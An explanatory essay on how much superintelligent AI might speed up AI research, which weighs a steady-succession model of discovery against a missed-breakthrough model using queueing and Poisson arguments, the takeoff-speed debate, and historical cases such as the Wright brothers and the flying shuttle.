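# How much would superintelligence speed up AI research? Steady progress versus missed breakthroughs

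## What is the question, and what are the two models of progress?

AI research is the work of making artificial intelligence systems more capable, or making systems of a given capability cheaper to build. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a growing share, enough that METR, an outside evaluator, has tried to gauge their effect inside the AI company Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

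Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including AI research. If such systems took over the research, how much faster would AI improve? Guesses range from a few times faster to a thousand times faster. Much of the disagreement is over whether past AI breakthroughs had only just become possible when people made them, or had been possible for years.

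The question comes partly from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and asked what might still limit progress once intelligence is plentiful, such as data or the speed of the physical world. Similarly, if an air force has no planes for new pilots to fly, the marginal return to hiring more pilots is near zero. The economist Benjamin Jones later built a formal model around the phrase. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the gain in any field as depending on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. Both works are about science in general. AI research differs from other fields because it produces better researchers,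 so gains can lead to further gains.

### What AI researchers do

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network. A program gives the network some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The quality of the trained network depends on the compute (the amount of computation available), the data, and the algorithms, which include both the network's design and the procedure for adjusting its numbers.

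*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. In a typical experiment, a researcher trains one small network with a change they suspect will help and another without it, then compares their errors on text that neither has seen. If the change looks good, the researcher tries it on a larger network. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stresses that this error is easy to check, and says that progress in this stage of training consists of lowering it.

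Better algorithms count as progress because they reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute. In their example, the compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. A company can use such a gain to train an equally capable system with less compute, or to train a better system with the same amount.

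Improvements in data belong in the same category. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that more of the gain came from the data than from the designs. The main improvements were in filtering text and generating artificial training text, which is ordinary work for a machine learning researcher.

Good algorithms also tend to work on tasks they weren't designed for. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to beat existing systems at translation, but it also proved good at predicting text in general and at generating images. So it makes some sense to treat "an idea" as a unit of AI progress, though some ideas contribute far more than others. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most innovations in training language models improved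 efficiency by less than 1.5 times. The move to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale.

### What a superintelligent researcher could add

Superintelligence could bring more workers, faster thought and better ideas. Amodei imagines millions of copies of one system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, develops the same picture more carefully. It studies how much AI could speed up progress on its own software without extra hardware, starting from AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, even if no AI has an idea that a good human researcher would not have had.

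*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, lists other advantages of this kind. AI workers would not get tired or ill. If only one member of the team understood some part of the project, the team could copy that member instead of waiting for it to be free. The essay offers a guess that these advantages might make AI several times more productive than people, even at equal intelligence.

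The speedup from running more copies of an AI researcher, and running them faster, can be roughly calculated, and the argument about it is mostly over how much a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce it. The speedup from better ideas is much harder to estimate, and the main dispute is about that. A researcher with better ideas chooses more promising experiments and learns more from the results, a skill people in the field call research taste. Such a researcher also notices connections that others have missed. How much this would speed up progress depends on how much human researchers overlook. If they already find each good idea within months of its becoming feasible, a superintelligence would find few left to discover, but if they often fail to, it would have years of missed ideas to work on.

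### The two models

*Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves open whether superintelligent AI would be about three times as productive as people at developing AI or about a thousand times. In the threefold case, progress is a "steady succession of small successes", and getting the information needed for each new one takes a lot of routine work. In the thousandfold case, people are "routinely failing to spot breakthrough opportunities" that the data they already have would have revealed. The essay advises preparing for either case.

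The contrast becomes sharper with dates attached. Say that an idea becomes available on the day when everything it needs exists: the earlier ideas it builds on, the data, and enough compute both to try it and to profit from it. The discovery lag is the time from that day to the day when somebody finds the idea and puts it to use. On the steady-succession model, lags are short, typically months, and breakthroughs follow one another about as fast as their ingredients turn up. On the missed-breakthrough model, lags often run to years, and the only missing ingredient is a person who sees the idea. ("Model" here means a picture of how progress works, not an AI system.)

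Amodei's favourite example of a long lag is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that is now a standard tool for editing genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general. The lag was about 25 years if nothing else needed for gene editing was missing during that time. The date of a discovery is usually recorded, but nobody records when it became possible, so arguments about a lag are nearly always about when it began. The same difficulty arises with the transformer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports a claim by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented it two years earlier.

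The pace of discovery gives no help here. Suppose that four important ideas become available each year and that researchers find four each year. The historical record looks the same whether each idea waited six months or five years. What differs is the number of ideas that are available today and that nobody has found, the stock of available ideas:

**stock of available ideas = rate at which ideas become available × average lag**

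Queueing theorists call this relation Little's law. If four customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop holds two customers on average. Similarly, with four ideas a year, a lag of six months leaves 4 × 0.5 = 2 ideas unfound, and a lag of five years leaves 4 × 5 = 20. A superintelligence that found the whole stock of unfound ideas at once would advance the field by half a year of progress in the first case and five years in the second. The yearly rate of ideas cancels out, so the stock equals the average lag when measured in years of progress at the old pace.

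This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has counted the ideas. It assumes a steady flow of equally important ideas, but AI ideas vary widely in importance. One overlooked idea as important as the transformer would outweigh many overlooked refinements. The historical sample of lags is also biased because it includes only ideas that somebody eventually found, and the ideas with the longest lags may still be undiscovered.

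### From better algorithms to faster AI progress

Algorithms are only part of AI progress, so a tenfold speed-up in finding them does not make AI improve ten times as fast. Let s be the share of recent progress that came from algorithms and a the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. If compute keeps growing as before, the overall progress multiplier, the number of times faster AI progress goes than it would with human researchers alone, is

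**M = s × a + (1 − s)**

With s = 0.5 and a = 10, M is 5.5.

Forethought assumes that s is one half, and a rough check supports this. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and another that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Efficiency and compute multiply each other, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for 48%. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress in the same collection, ten times a year, would raise s to about two thirds and M to about 7. Forethought also holds compute fixed in its simulations, which removes the (1 − s) term and turns a tenfold speed-up in software into a fivefold one overall. The formula separates algorithms from compute too cleanly, because some algorithmic gains appear only at large amounts of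 compute.

Roughly, a gain is modest if AI progress goes a few times faster than it would with human researchers alone, and enormous if it goes tens of times faster or more, averaged over at least a year. A tenfold gain falls between the two. Jones sets the threshold for "transformative" AI at tenfold, reasoning that the industrial revolution raised economic growth by something like 10 to 20 times. Even a modest gain would be substantial, since at three times the usual speed, a decade of AI progress takes three years and four months.

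### Why neither model settles the size of the gain

The size of the gains is less closely tied to the choice of model than it seems, although *Intermediate Superintelligence* pairs the steady-succession model with modest gains and the missed-breakthrough model with enormous ones.

If superintelligence found all 20 overlooked ideas from the five-year lag within a year, along with the usual four, that year would produce 24 ideas instead of four. Then a would be 6 and, with s at one half, M would be 3.5, which is a modest gain by the definition above. The following year, no overlooked ideas would be left and the pace would return to four a year.

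The result changes if each idea found makes others available. Suppose each one makes b more available, and superintelligence finds those within the same year. Twenty finds then lead to 20b more, which lead to 20b² more, and so on, for a total of 20 / (1 − b) as long as b is below one.

| Average lag | Further ideas each find opens (b) | Ideas found in the year | Speed-up of algorithms (a) | Overall multiplier (M) |
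|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 24 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 0 | 24 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 44 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 years | 0.9 | 204 | 51 | 26 |

A six-month lag with b at 0.9 gives the same year as a five-year lag with b at zero. So even if people do miss breakthroughs for years, the gain may not be enormous.

How fast a superintelligence could empty the stock depends partly on how many of the discoveries can be made at once. Amodei distinguishes discoveries with "serial dependence", which have to be made in order, from independent ones that researchers can pursue in parallel, and thinks that many or most of the big discoveries in biology are independent. The faster the stock empties, the higher and briefer the spike in progress. On what happens afterwards, Jones contrasts the "fishing out" of ideas, where each advance makes the next harder, with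 progress that opens up more possibilities. From evidence on economic growth and the long improvement of computer chips, Jones expects a surge in AI to speed up progress more at first than in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues allow for both temporary "growth spurts" and self-sustaining acceleration.

The steady-succession model's upper limit is just as loosely constrained. Breakthroughs may arrive as soon as their ingredients do, but researchers make many of those ingredients. Suppose that each idea becomes possible once the previous project's results are in, and that each project takes ten weeks of people writing code and analysing results, plus two weeks of waiting for computers to finish. AI that did the people's part 30 times as fast would complete a project in about two and a third weeks, so ideas would come about five times as fast even if researchers had missed no breakthroughs.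 With no waiting, ideas would come 30 times as fast, giving an M of 15.5, well above what the unaided five-year stock gives. If projects instead took two weeks of work and ten of waiting, the same AI would speed things up by about a fifth.

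## Why think breakthroughs arrive about as soon as they can?

The case for short lags starts with competition. Thousands of people are trying to improve AI, and many of them read the same papers. Whoever finds a good method first can expect money or a reputation from it. Most new methods also extend or combine older ones, so by the time the last idea a method needs appears, many people already know the others. It would be odd if none of them combined those ideas for five years.

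How odd a long delay would be depends on how likely each person is to see the idea. Suppose n people could find it, each with the same small chance p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The average wait is then 1 / (n × p) years. A thousand researchers with a chance of 0.2% each would take six months on average. With a chance of 0.02% each, they would take five years. Having more researchers shortens the wait, but it can't make up for p being close to zero, as it is when nobody takes the idea seriously. Researchers also aren't really independent, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

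### Multiple discovery

If people soon find whatever is within reach, several of them should often find the same thing at about the same time. Sociologists call this multiple discovery and have collected examples for over a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to the writer Kevin Kelly (2010), who quotes two of their examples. Five people claimed the steamboat, and at least six claimed the electric railway, which they suggested was inevitable once there were railways and electric motors. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone filing reached the patent office in 1876 just a few hours before Elisha Gray's, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

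The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper that drew on more than 260 cases. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes its central claim, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which means that only discoveries made once need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was that other people independently repeated discoveries that Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist, had left unpublished. This is better evidence than a race to the patent office, because no publication had given the later discoverers a reason to stop looking. But it also shows that the wait for rediscovery could be long. Cavendish had worked out a form of Ohm's law by 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

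Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition leaves room for long lags, since knowledge and tools can be ready for years before enough investigators take up the problem. The study of multiple discoveries is itself an example. People had noticed such discoveries repeatedly for at least a century and a half, which Merton took as confirmation of the hypothesis, yet hardly anyone built on Ogburn and Thomas's list of them in the forty years after it appeared.

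### What chance alone would produce

Even people searching at random will sometimes find the same thing, so a list of multiples doesn't show that any of the discoveries were inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested describing them with the Poisson distribution, which gives the number of times an event happens when it has many opportunities but is unlikely at each one. If people find each idea μ times on average, the probability that they find a particular idea exactly k times is

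**P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!**

where e is about 2.718, k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. Take 1,000 ideas and an average of one find per idea. People then find about 368 of the ideas once, 184 twice and 80 three or more times. They miss the other 368 entirely. That makes 264 multiple discoveries, enough for an impressive list, in a world where people never find over a third of the ideas.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model in 1978, according to *Abstracts 1-199*, his summaries of his own papers. The model predicted almost all the variation in how many people shared each discovery on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. Simonton concluded that a large proportion of potential discoveries must be "total failures", meaning that nobody makes them. In a 1979 follow-up with 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared chance with two other explanations, that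 the times were ripe and that the discoverers were geniuses. Chance did best, followed by ripeness.

We can estimate how many ideas nobody found from a list of successes, because in a Poisson distribution the ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries equals μ/3. If a list contains one threefold discovery for every three twofold ones, μ is 1, and the formula then gives the share of ideas found zero times. The table gives this share for three values of μ.

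| Average finds per idea (μ) | Never found | Found once | Found twice or more | Multiples as a share of all ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

On this model, few ideas go unfound only if most of those found are multiples. However, the share never found is a shaky extrapolation. Simonton later ran six computer simulations with different assumptions, for instance about whether scientists hear of each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but the number of ideas nobody found varied.

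### How often scientists collide

Researchers can measure the last column of the table. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews the attempts and puts the figure at 2–3% for academic papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publishing, and these records show two teams working on the same protein for 2.9% of proteins. For US patents, disputes over who invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02%.

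These rates look like strong evidence against the steady-succession model. Clancy imagines a researcher who drops an idea that somebody else has a 2–3% chance per year of publishing. The chance that it stays unpublished for 20 years is 54–67%. By the formula at the start of this section, the average wait for somebody else to publish it is about 40 years. If the average wait were six months, a researcher who took a year to finish a project would face an 86% chance that somebody else found the same idea in the meantime.

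The 40 years may be an overestimate, partly because researchers avoid working on the same questions. If every team in a field picked a different question and answered it promptly, there would be no multiple discoveries even though the lags were short. Publication also prevents some multiple discoveries, because researchers who read about a result stop trying to find it.

The more important reason is that some ideas attract far more researchers than others. In structural biology, proteins that looked likely to attract many citations drew far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins got almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year instead of 2–3%, which would cut the chance that it goes undiscovered for 20 years to 12%. The higher rate fits the steady-succession model much better, though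 it still means an average wait of about ten years. It is also a guess, and could be far too low for a problem that several rich companies are working on.

Clancy expects ideas to be neglected most when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Some advances in AI have obvious value, such as a change that lowers prediction error in a small test. It was less obvious in advance that a network designed for translation would become the basis of nearly everything else in the field.

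The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians partly apart for decades, which provides a rougher test. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had been stuck for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that people there had done a lot of work on such problems. So one large and able community had missed things that another had found. But Clancy notes that Soviet ideas did not clearly have a large effect on the overall quality of American mathematics when they arrived. Either the most important results had already reached Americans, or Americans had found them independently.

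### Would a crowded field leave a large gain untaken?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes an argument that applies more directly to AI companies. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is about whether AI's effects on the world will build up gradually or arrive all at once. He argues that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying, somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and it will be nearly as useful. When the better version arrives, it is only a small improvement on what people already have.

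A common objection is that human intelligence seems to have appeared suddenly. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours but no science or industry. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so it could easily leave a large improvement in that ability unmade. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the argument as being that a company that could make its product ten times better with a trivial change would do so. It compares the chimpanzee case to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Revenue would leap when the company finally set one up, but a company that cared about profit probably wouldn't have gone years without one.

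Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden change, replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact.

The argument is convincing for improvements that are both large and easy to spot. It is weaker for improvements that only look easy afterwards, because a company can't pursue a gain that nobody there has thought of. It also doesn't rule out a large stock of small gains. If there were 100 unfound changes that each made training 5% more efficient, and their effects multiplied, together they would make it about 130 times as efficient. Companies might sensibly leave many of them unfound if finding each one took more of a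 researcher's time than it was worth. Cheap AI labour would make more of them worth finding, even if no human had missed anything obvious.

Small gains are central to the economist Robin Hanson's view of innovation. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he expected AI to develop like industry, through many inventions by many people over decades. Each invention would make others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. If most progress comes from small gains, one brilliant insight won't put any researcher far ahead.

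Hanson also uses citations as a rough measure of how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few big advances. In every field, a few papers get a large share of the citations, and the distribution seems about as uneven in computer science as elsewhere. So AI doesn't look unusually dependent on big advances. But citations measure attention, and a paper can get thousands of them for a dataset or a convenient piece of software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured efficiency instead, and found that the typical gain was small but that most of the progress came from the transformer.

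### Jumps and smooth curves

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which was much faster than the fastest ships. Another was the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells several times higher than any earlier weapon but achieved little militarily. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people credit with starting the current boom in AI, was not among the ten.

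The group looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so its count of ten events in 38 trends can't be used to estimate how common jumps are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to sample technologies without that bias and got a rate of about 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI reaching human level should be closer to 5%, partly because people had been working on AI for 60 years and might already have found the easiest ideas.

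Of these cases, the transatlantic flight is the most useful for understanding lags. Aeroplanes had been improving for years before one could cross the ocean, and as soon as one could, the record time for the crossing fell sharply. So a big jump can happen with no lag if somebody uses the last ingredient as soon as it arrives. We can learn about the size of the steps in progress by counting jumps, but very little about how long each step had been possible.

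A smooth curve can also be made up of many separate breakthroughs. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, made this point in September 2026 in the conversation *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). O'Neill's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. On a logarithmic scale it looked like a straight line for decades, but keeping it straight took many distinct innovations. O'Neill thinks language models have followed the same pattern. When gains from training on more text began to diminish, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, started a new curve.

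The curve would look equally smooth whether the next breakthrough came as soon as it was possible, as a supporter of the steady-succession model could say, or only when people needed it. While more text was still producing large gains, researchers had less reason to try something else, and a method could have sat unused until the old one ran into trouble. O'Neill's own worry was that progress could level off if keeping the line straight requires another such breakthrough and AI trained by current methods can't find it.

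### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Moore's law is also the best-known example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They split growth into two factors:

**growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers**

Chips kept improving at a roughly constant rate, but sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher, measured this way, fell by about 7% a year. The economists also found declines in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

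We would expect this if people quickly take the easy ideas and leave the hard ones. If an ordinary amount of extra effort could uncover many more breakthroughs, 18 times as many people should have made chips improve considerably faster.

But the study measures how much work each improvement takes, and an idea that takes a lot of work can still go unfound for years. Productivity might also fall because the extra researchers crowd into the same few topics, duplicating each other's work and neglecting other topics. Or newcomers might have more to learn before they can contribute, so they specialise more narrowly and miss connections between fields. In both cases, the stock of unfound ideas could be growing even as each new idea takes more work to find. A superintelligence that had read the whole literature would then have an advantage that adding specialists could not provide. That advantage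 would be much smaller if ideas took more work because testing them required larger experiments.

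## Why think people often miss breakthroughs within reach?

Competition speeds up a discovery only if people are competing to make it. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano, who expects companies to take large gains early, was describing a world without secrets in the investor Peter Thiel's sense. A "Thielian secret" is something important that people could find out today but few know. Thiel thinks people have to believe in such secrets before they will look for them, and that fewer people in rich countries now do.

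Yudkowsky put the disagreement in terms of money. If there were no secrets about how to build very powerful AI, nobody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before somebody else had spent a hundred million on it. He thinks technology rarely works like that, because a field can attract a lot of money while little of it goes to the approach that turns out to matter. One of his examples was AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind that beat a world-class Go player in 2016. Other companies were spending billions on better software, but he said this investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap", and he knew of no other team of about 15 people, with a large company's computers behind it, that was trying to build anything similar.

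This fits the formula for the average wait, 1 / (n × p), if n counts only the people working on the right approach. If a field has 10,000 researchers but only ten work on the neglected approach that would succeed, and each has a 2% chance of success per year, the average wait is five years.

Christiano accepted that AlphaGo was a leap. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), he guessed that its successor AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. He thought this was because hardly anybody had spent money on Go programs before. So he and Yudkowsky both expect leaps in neglected areas, but they disagree about whether something as valuable as the route to powerful AI would stay neglected. Yudkowsky also admitted that people who left the crowd may get more attention in histories because they make better stories.

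### The Wright brothers

The same argument came up over the Wright brothers, who made the first controlled flight in a powered aeroplane in December 1903. In Christiano, Ngo and colleagues (2021), Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger attributed to Yudkowsky the view that the brothers succeeded because they knew a secret. He attributed to Christiano the view that lots of people could see that somebody could build a flying machine, but that it wouldn't make them rich, and the Wrights happened to care more about flying than about money.

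Christiano replied that the Wright brothers did know "a bit of stuff", but that making an invention valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that bigger rewards attract more people. He had said earlier that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it was important, and that this was closely related to why so few people were working on it.

The early history of flying partly supports him. The Wrights' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and the first scheduled aeroplane service didn't open until 1914. But the US War Department cared enough to give Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a flying machine. Langley's engine was more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', but his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before their flight. He also had more money, so the brothers must have known something useful that he didn't. They had concentrated on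 control, practising for three years on gliders that they steered by twisting the wings. They had also tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel.

It's harder to say how long powered flight had been possible. Petrol engines date from the 1880s, and light enough ones had existed for perhaps ten years when the Wrights flew. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew a powered aeroplane in Paris in 1906, so powered flight might not have come much later without the Wrights, although Europeans had heard about their gliders by then. But a glider needs no engine. George Cayley had built one that could carry a person by 1853, and adding good controls took little more than wood, wire and cloth. The controlled glider may therefore have come fifty years later than it could have, compared with ten for powered flight.

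### Inventions that seem to come late

Some much simpler inventions seem to have been within reach for longer before anyone made them. To weave cloth, a weaver passes a shuttle carrying thread back and forth across the loom. Weavers did this by hand until 1733, when the English inventor John Kay put a wooden box at each side to catch the shuttle and added a string to jerk it across at high speed. The historian Anton Howes, in *Is Innovation in Human Nature*, points out that Kay needed only wood and string, and no special skill or new science. Kay used his "flying shuttle" on wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, so many people would have liked to weave faster. Howes's explanation, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, is that people often fail to innovate simply because it never occurs to them.

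Howes cites the 19th-century inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that millions of weavers had used the ordinary shuttle for more than five thousand years without speeding it up. That probably overstates the lag, because Kay was improving a horizontal loom with foot pedals, which spread in Europe only around the 11th century. About 700 years is a fairer figure. Demand for faster weaving was also weaker than it might seem, because it took several people spinning by hand to supply one weaver with yarn, and good spinning machines arrived only in the 1760s.

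Kay's experience suggests another explanation. According to *Is Innovation in Human Nature*, the flying shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour, competitors pirated the patent at once, and Kay had to move to France. Howes mentions this to show that good institutions can't explain why Kay invented it. But bad institutions could explain why nobody invented it earlier, or why we don't know about it if somebody did. A medieval weaver with the same idea would have had good reason to keep quiet. Even so, none of these explanations easily accounts for a 700-year delay, and the flying shuttle remains one of the best examples of a long lag.

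The bicycle is a more complicated case. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. Pedals on the front wheel came in the 1860s, and the modern design, with a chain to the back wheel, in 1885. In *Why Did We Wait So Long for the Bicycle?* (2019), Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues that the right design wasn't obvious, because for centuries inventors had tried to build human-powered carriages with four wheels. He also thinks that a bicycle many people would buy probably needed better materials and manufacturing, and that wider economic and cultural conditions mattered.

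The 1885 bicycle came only five years after Hans Renold patented the modern roller chain, so its lag was short. Drais's machine had no chain, pedals or rubber tyres, and a medieval cartwright could probably have made a crude one. But it would have been miserable to ride on medieval roads, and anybody who could afford one might have preferred a horse. In a discussion of *Conversation on Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a reader who compiled a table of technologies counted the bicycle as a sudden jump, but noted that Drais's machine appeared when there were few horses. If a shortage of horses created the demand for it, Drais met that demand quickly.

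People single out inventions like these because they seem to have come late, so the examples are a poor guide to how common long lags are. They do show that a lag can last centuries, even in a trade with a huge number of workers. But unlike AI researchers, whose job is to experiment, weavers had little time or reason to do so.

### Discoveries waiting in the library

In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson showed that two groups of scientists could each publish half of an idea without anybody putting the halves together. People with Raynaud's disease lose blood flow to their fingers in the cold. One set of papers reported that these people tended to have unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped together, and blood vessels that tightened too readily. Another set reported that eating fish oil had the opposite effects.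 Researchers in one field hardly ever cited the other. Swanson, who had no medical training, read both sets and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

DiGiacomo and colleagues (1989) tested fish oil against olive oil in 32 patients. Among those whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks when the researchers chilled their hands, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. The trial was small, but it supported an idea Swanson had got from reading alone.

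Much of the research on fish oil and blood was less than ten years old in 1986, so the connection had probably been there to find for only a few years. Swanson's success also makes the search look easier than it is. If medicine has 10,000 topics, there are about 50 million pairs, and many will have a plausible link that turns out to be useless. A superintelligence could read everything and list the links in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to run the trials. Its advantage would be larger where good judgement could rule out most of the links before any trials.

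Other ideas sit in a single paper that few people read. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for such papers among 22 million, giving each a score that is high if scientists ignored it for decades and then suddenly cited it a lot. The score uses a straight line on a graph from the paper's citations in the year it came out to its citations in its best year. For every year in between, the distance the paper fell below the line is divided by that year's citations (or by one, if it had none), and the results are added up. The scores varied smoothly, with no gap between "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree and not a rare accident. Many of the highest scorers became important in a different field from the one they came from.

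Two of those papers show how hard it is to infer a lag from such a score. Hummers and Offeman published a way of making graphite oxide in 1958. Citations took off about half a century later, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and graphite oxide was a convenient starting point for making it. Before that, there was little reason to care about the method. In 1901 Karl Pearson described what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers. His paper's citations rose only around 2000, but the idea hadn't really been neglected. Statisticians had been using the technique for decades without citing him, and doing it on large datasets takes a computer.

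Swanson's example and the sleeping beauties start from successes. Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature*, came closer to a fair test. They trained a simple program on 3.3 million abstracts to give each word a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. They then ranked materials by how closely their lists matched the one for "thermoelectric", a word for materials that turn heat into electricity. A material could rank highly even if no abstract had mentioned it alongside that word.

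To see whether the rankings would have been useful in the past, the team retrained the program 18 times, each time using only abstracts from before a given year, from 2001 on. Each time, they took the top 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, scientists were eight times as likely to study one of these within five years as an unstudied material picked at random. One of the best thermoelectrics known in 2019, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have been in the top five about four years before scientists reported it.

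The program ranked every candidate, so the researchers couldn't pick out only the successes. But they counted a material as a hit if somebody studied it, whether or not it was any good. The program may partly have learned what scientists were likely to study next. That would still be useful, but it would show that the program could predict the field's work a few years ahead, not that the field had missed anything for long. Also, eight times a small chance can still be a small chance. Still, the result suggests that old papers contain usable hints nobody has acted on, since a program with no understanding of chemistry could find some of them.

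### What the first smarter mind would find

The evidence so far concerns only ideas that people eventually found. There may be others that no human could ever find, and all of them would be left for the first mind that could. Many people have searched at every level of human ability, so thousands of good physicists have already had a chance to find any idea that a good physicist could have had. But nobody has ever searched at a level well above the best human.

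A toy calculation shows how sharp the change could be. Suppose there are 100,000 researchers whose ability follows a bell curve. If ability is measured in standard deviations above their average, about one researcher in 44 is at two or higher. Suppose also that each idea requires a certain level of ability. Researchers below that level can't find the idea, and each researcher at or above it has a 1% chance per year of finding it.

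| Ability the idea needs (standard deviations above average) | Researchers who have it | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,275 | 16 days |
| 3 | 135 | 9 months |
| 4 | 3 | 32 years |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3,500 years |

People in this field find most ideas almost as soon as they become possible, as the steady-succession model predicts. But ideas just beyond the ability of the best of them would go undiscovered for thousands of years. If real research is anything like this, we can infer very little from short lags in the past about what a superintelligence would find.

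The weak point is the assumption of a sharp cutoff. People break hard problems into easier steps, work together, and invent notation that makes difficult ideas manageable. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, but teenagers now learn it. If the 135 researchers at level three or above each had a hundredth of the usual chance of finding a level-five idea, the average wait would drop from 3,500 years to about 70.

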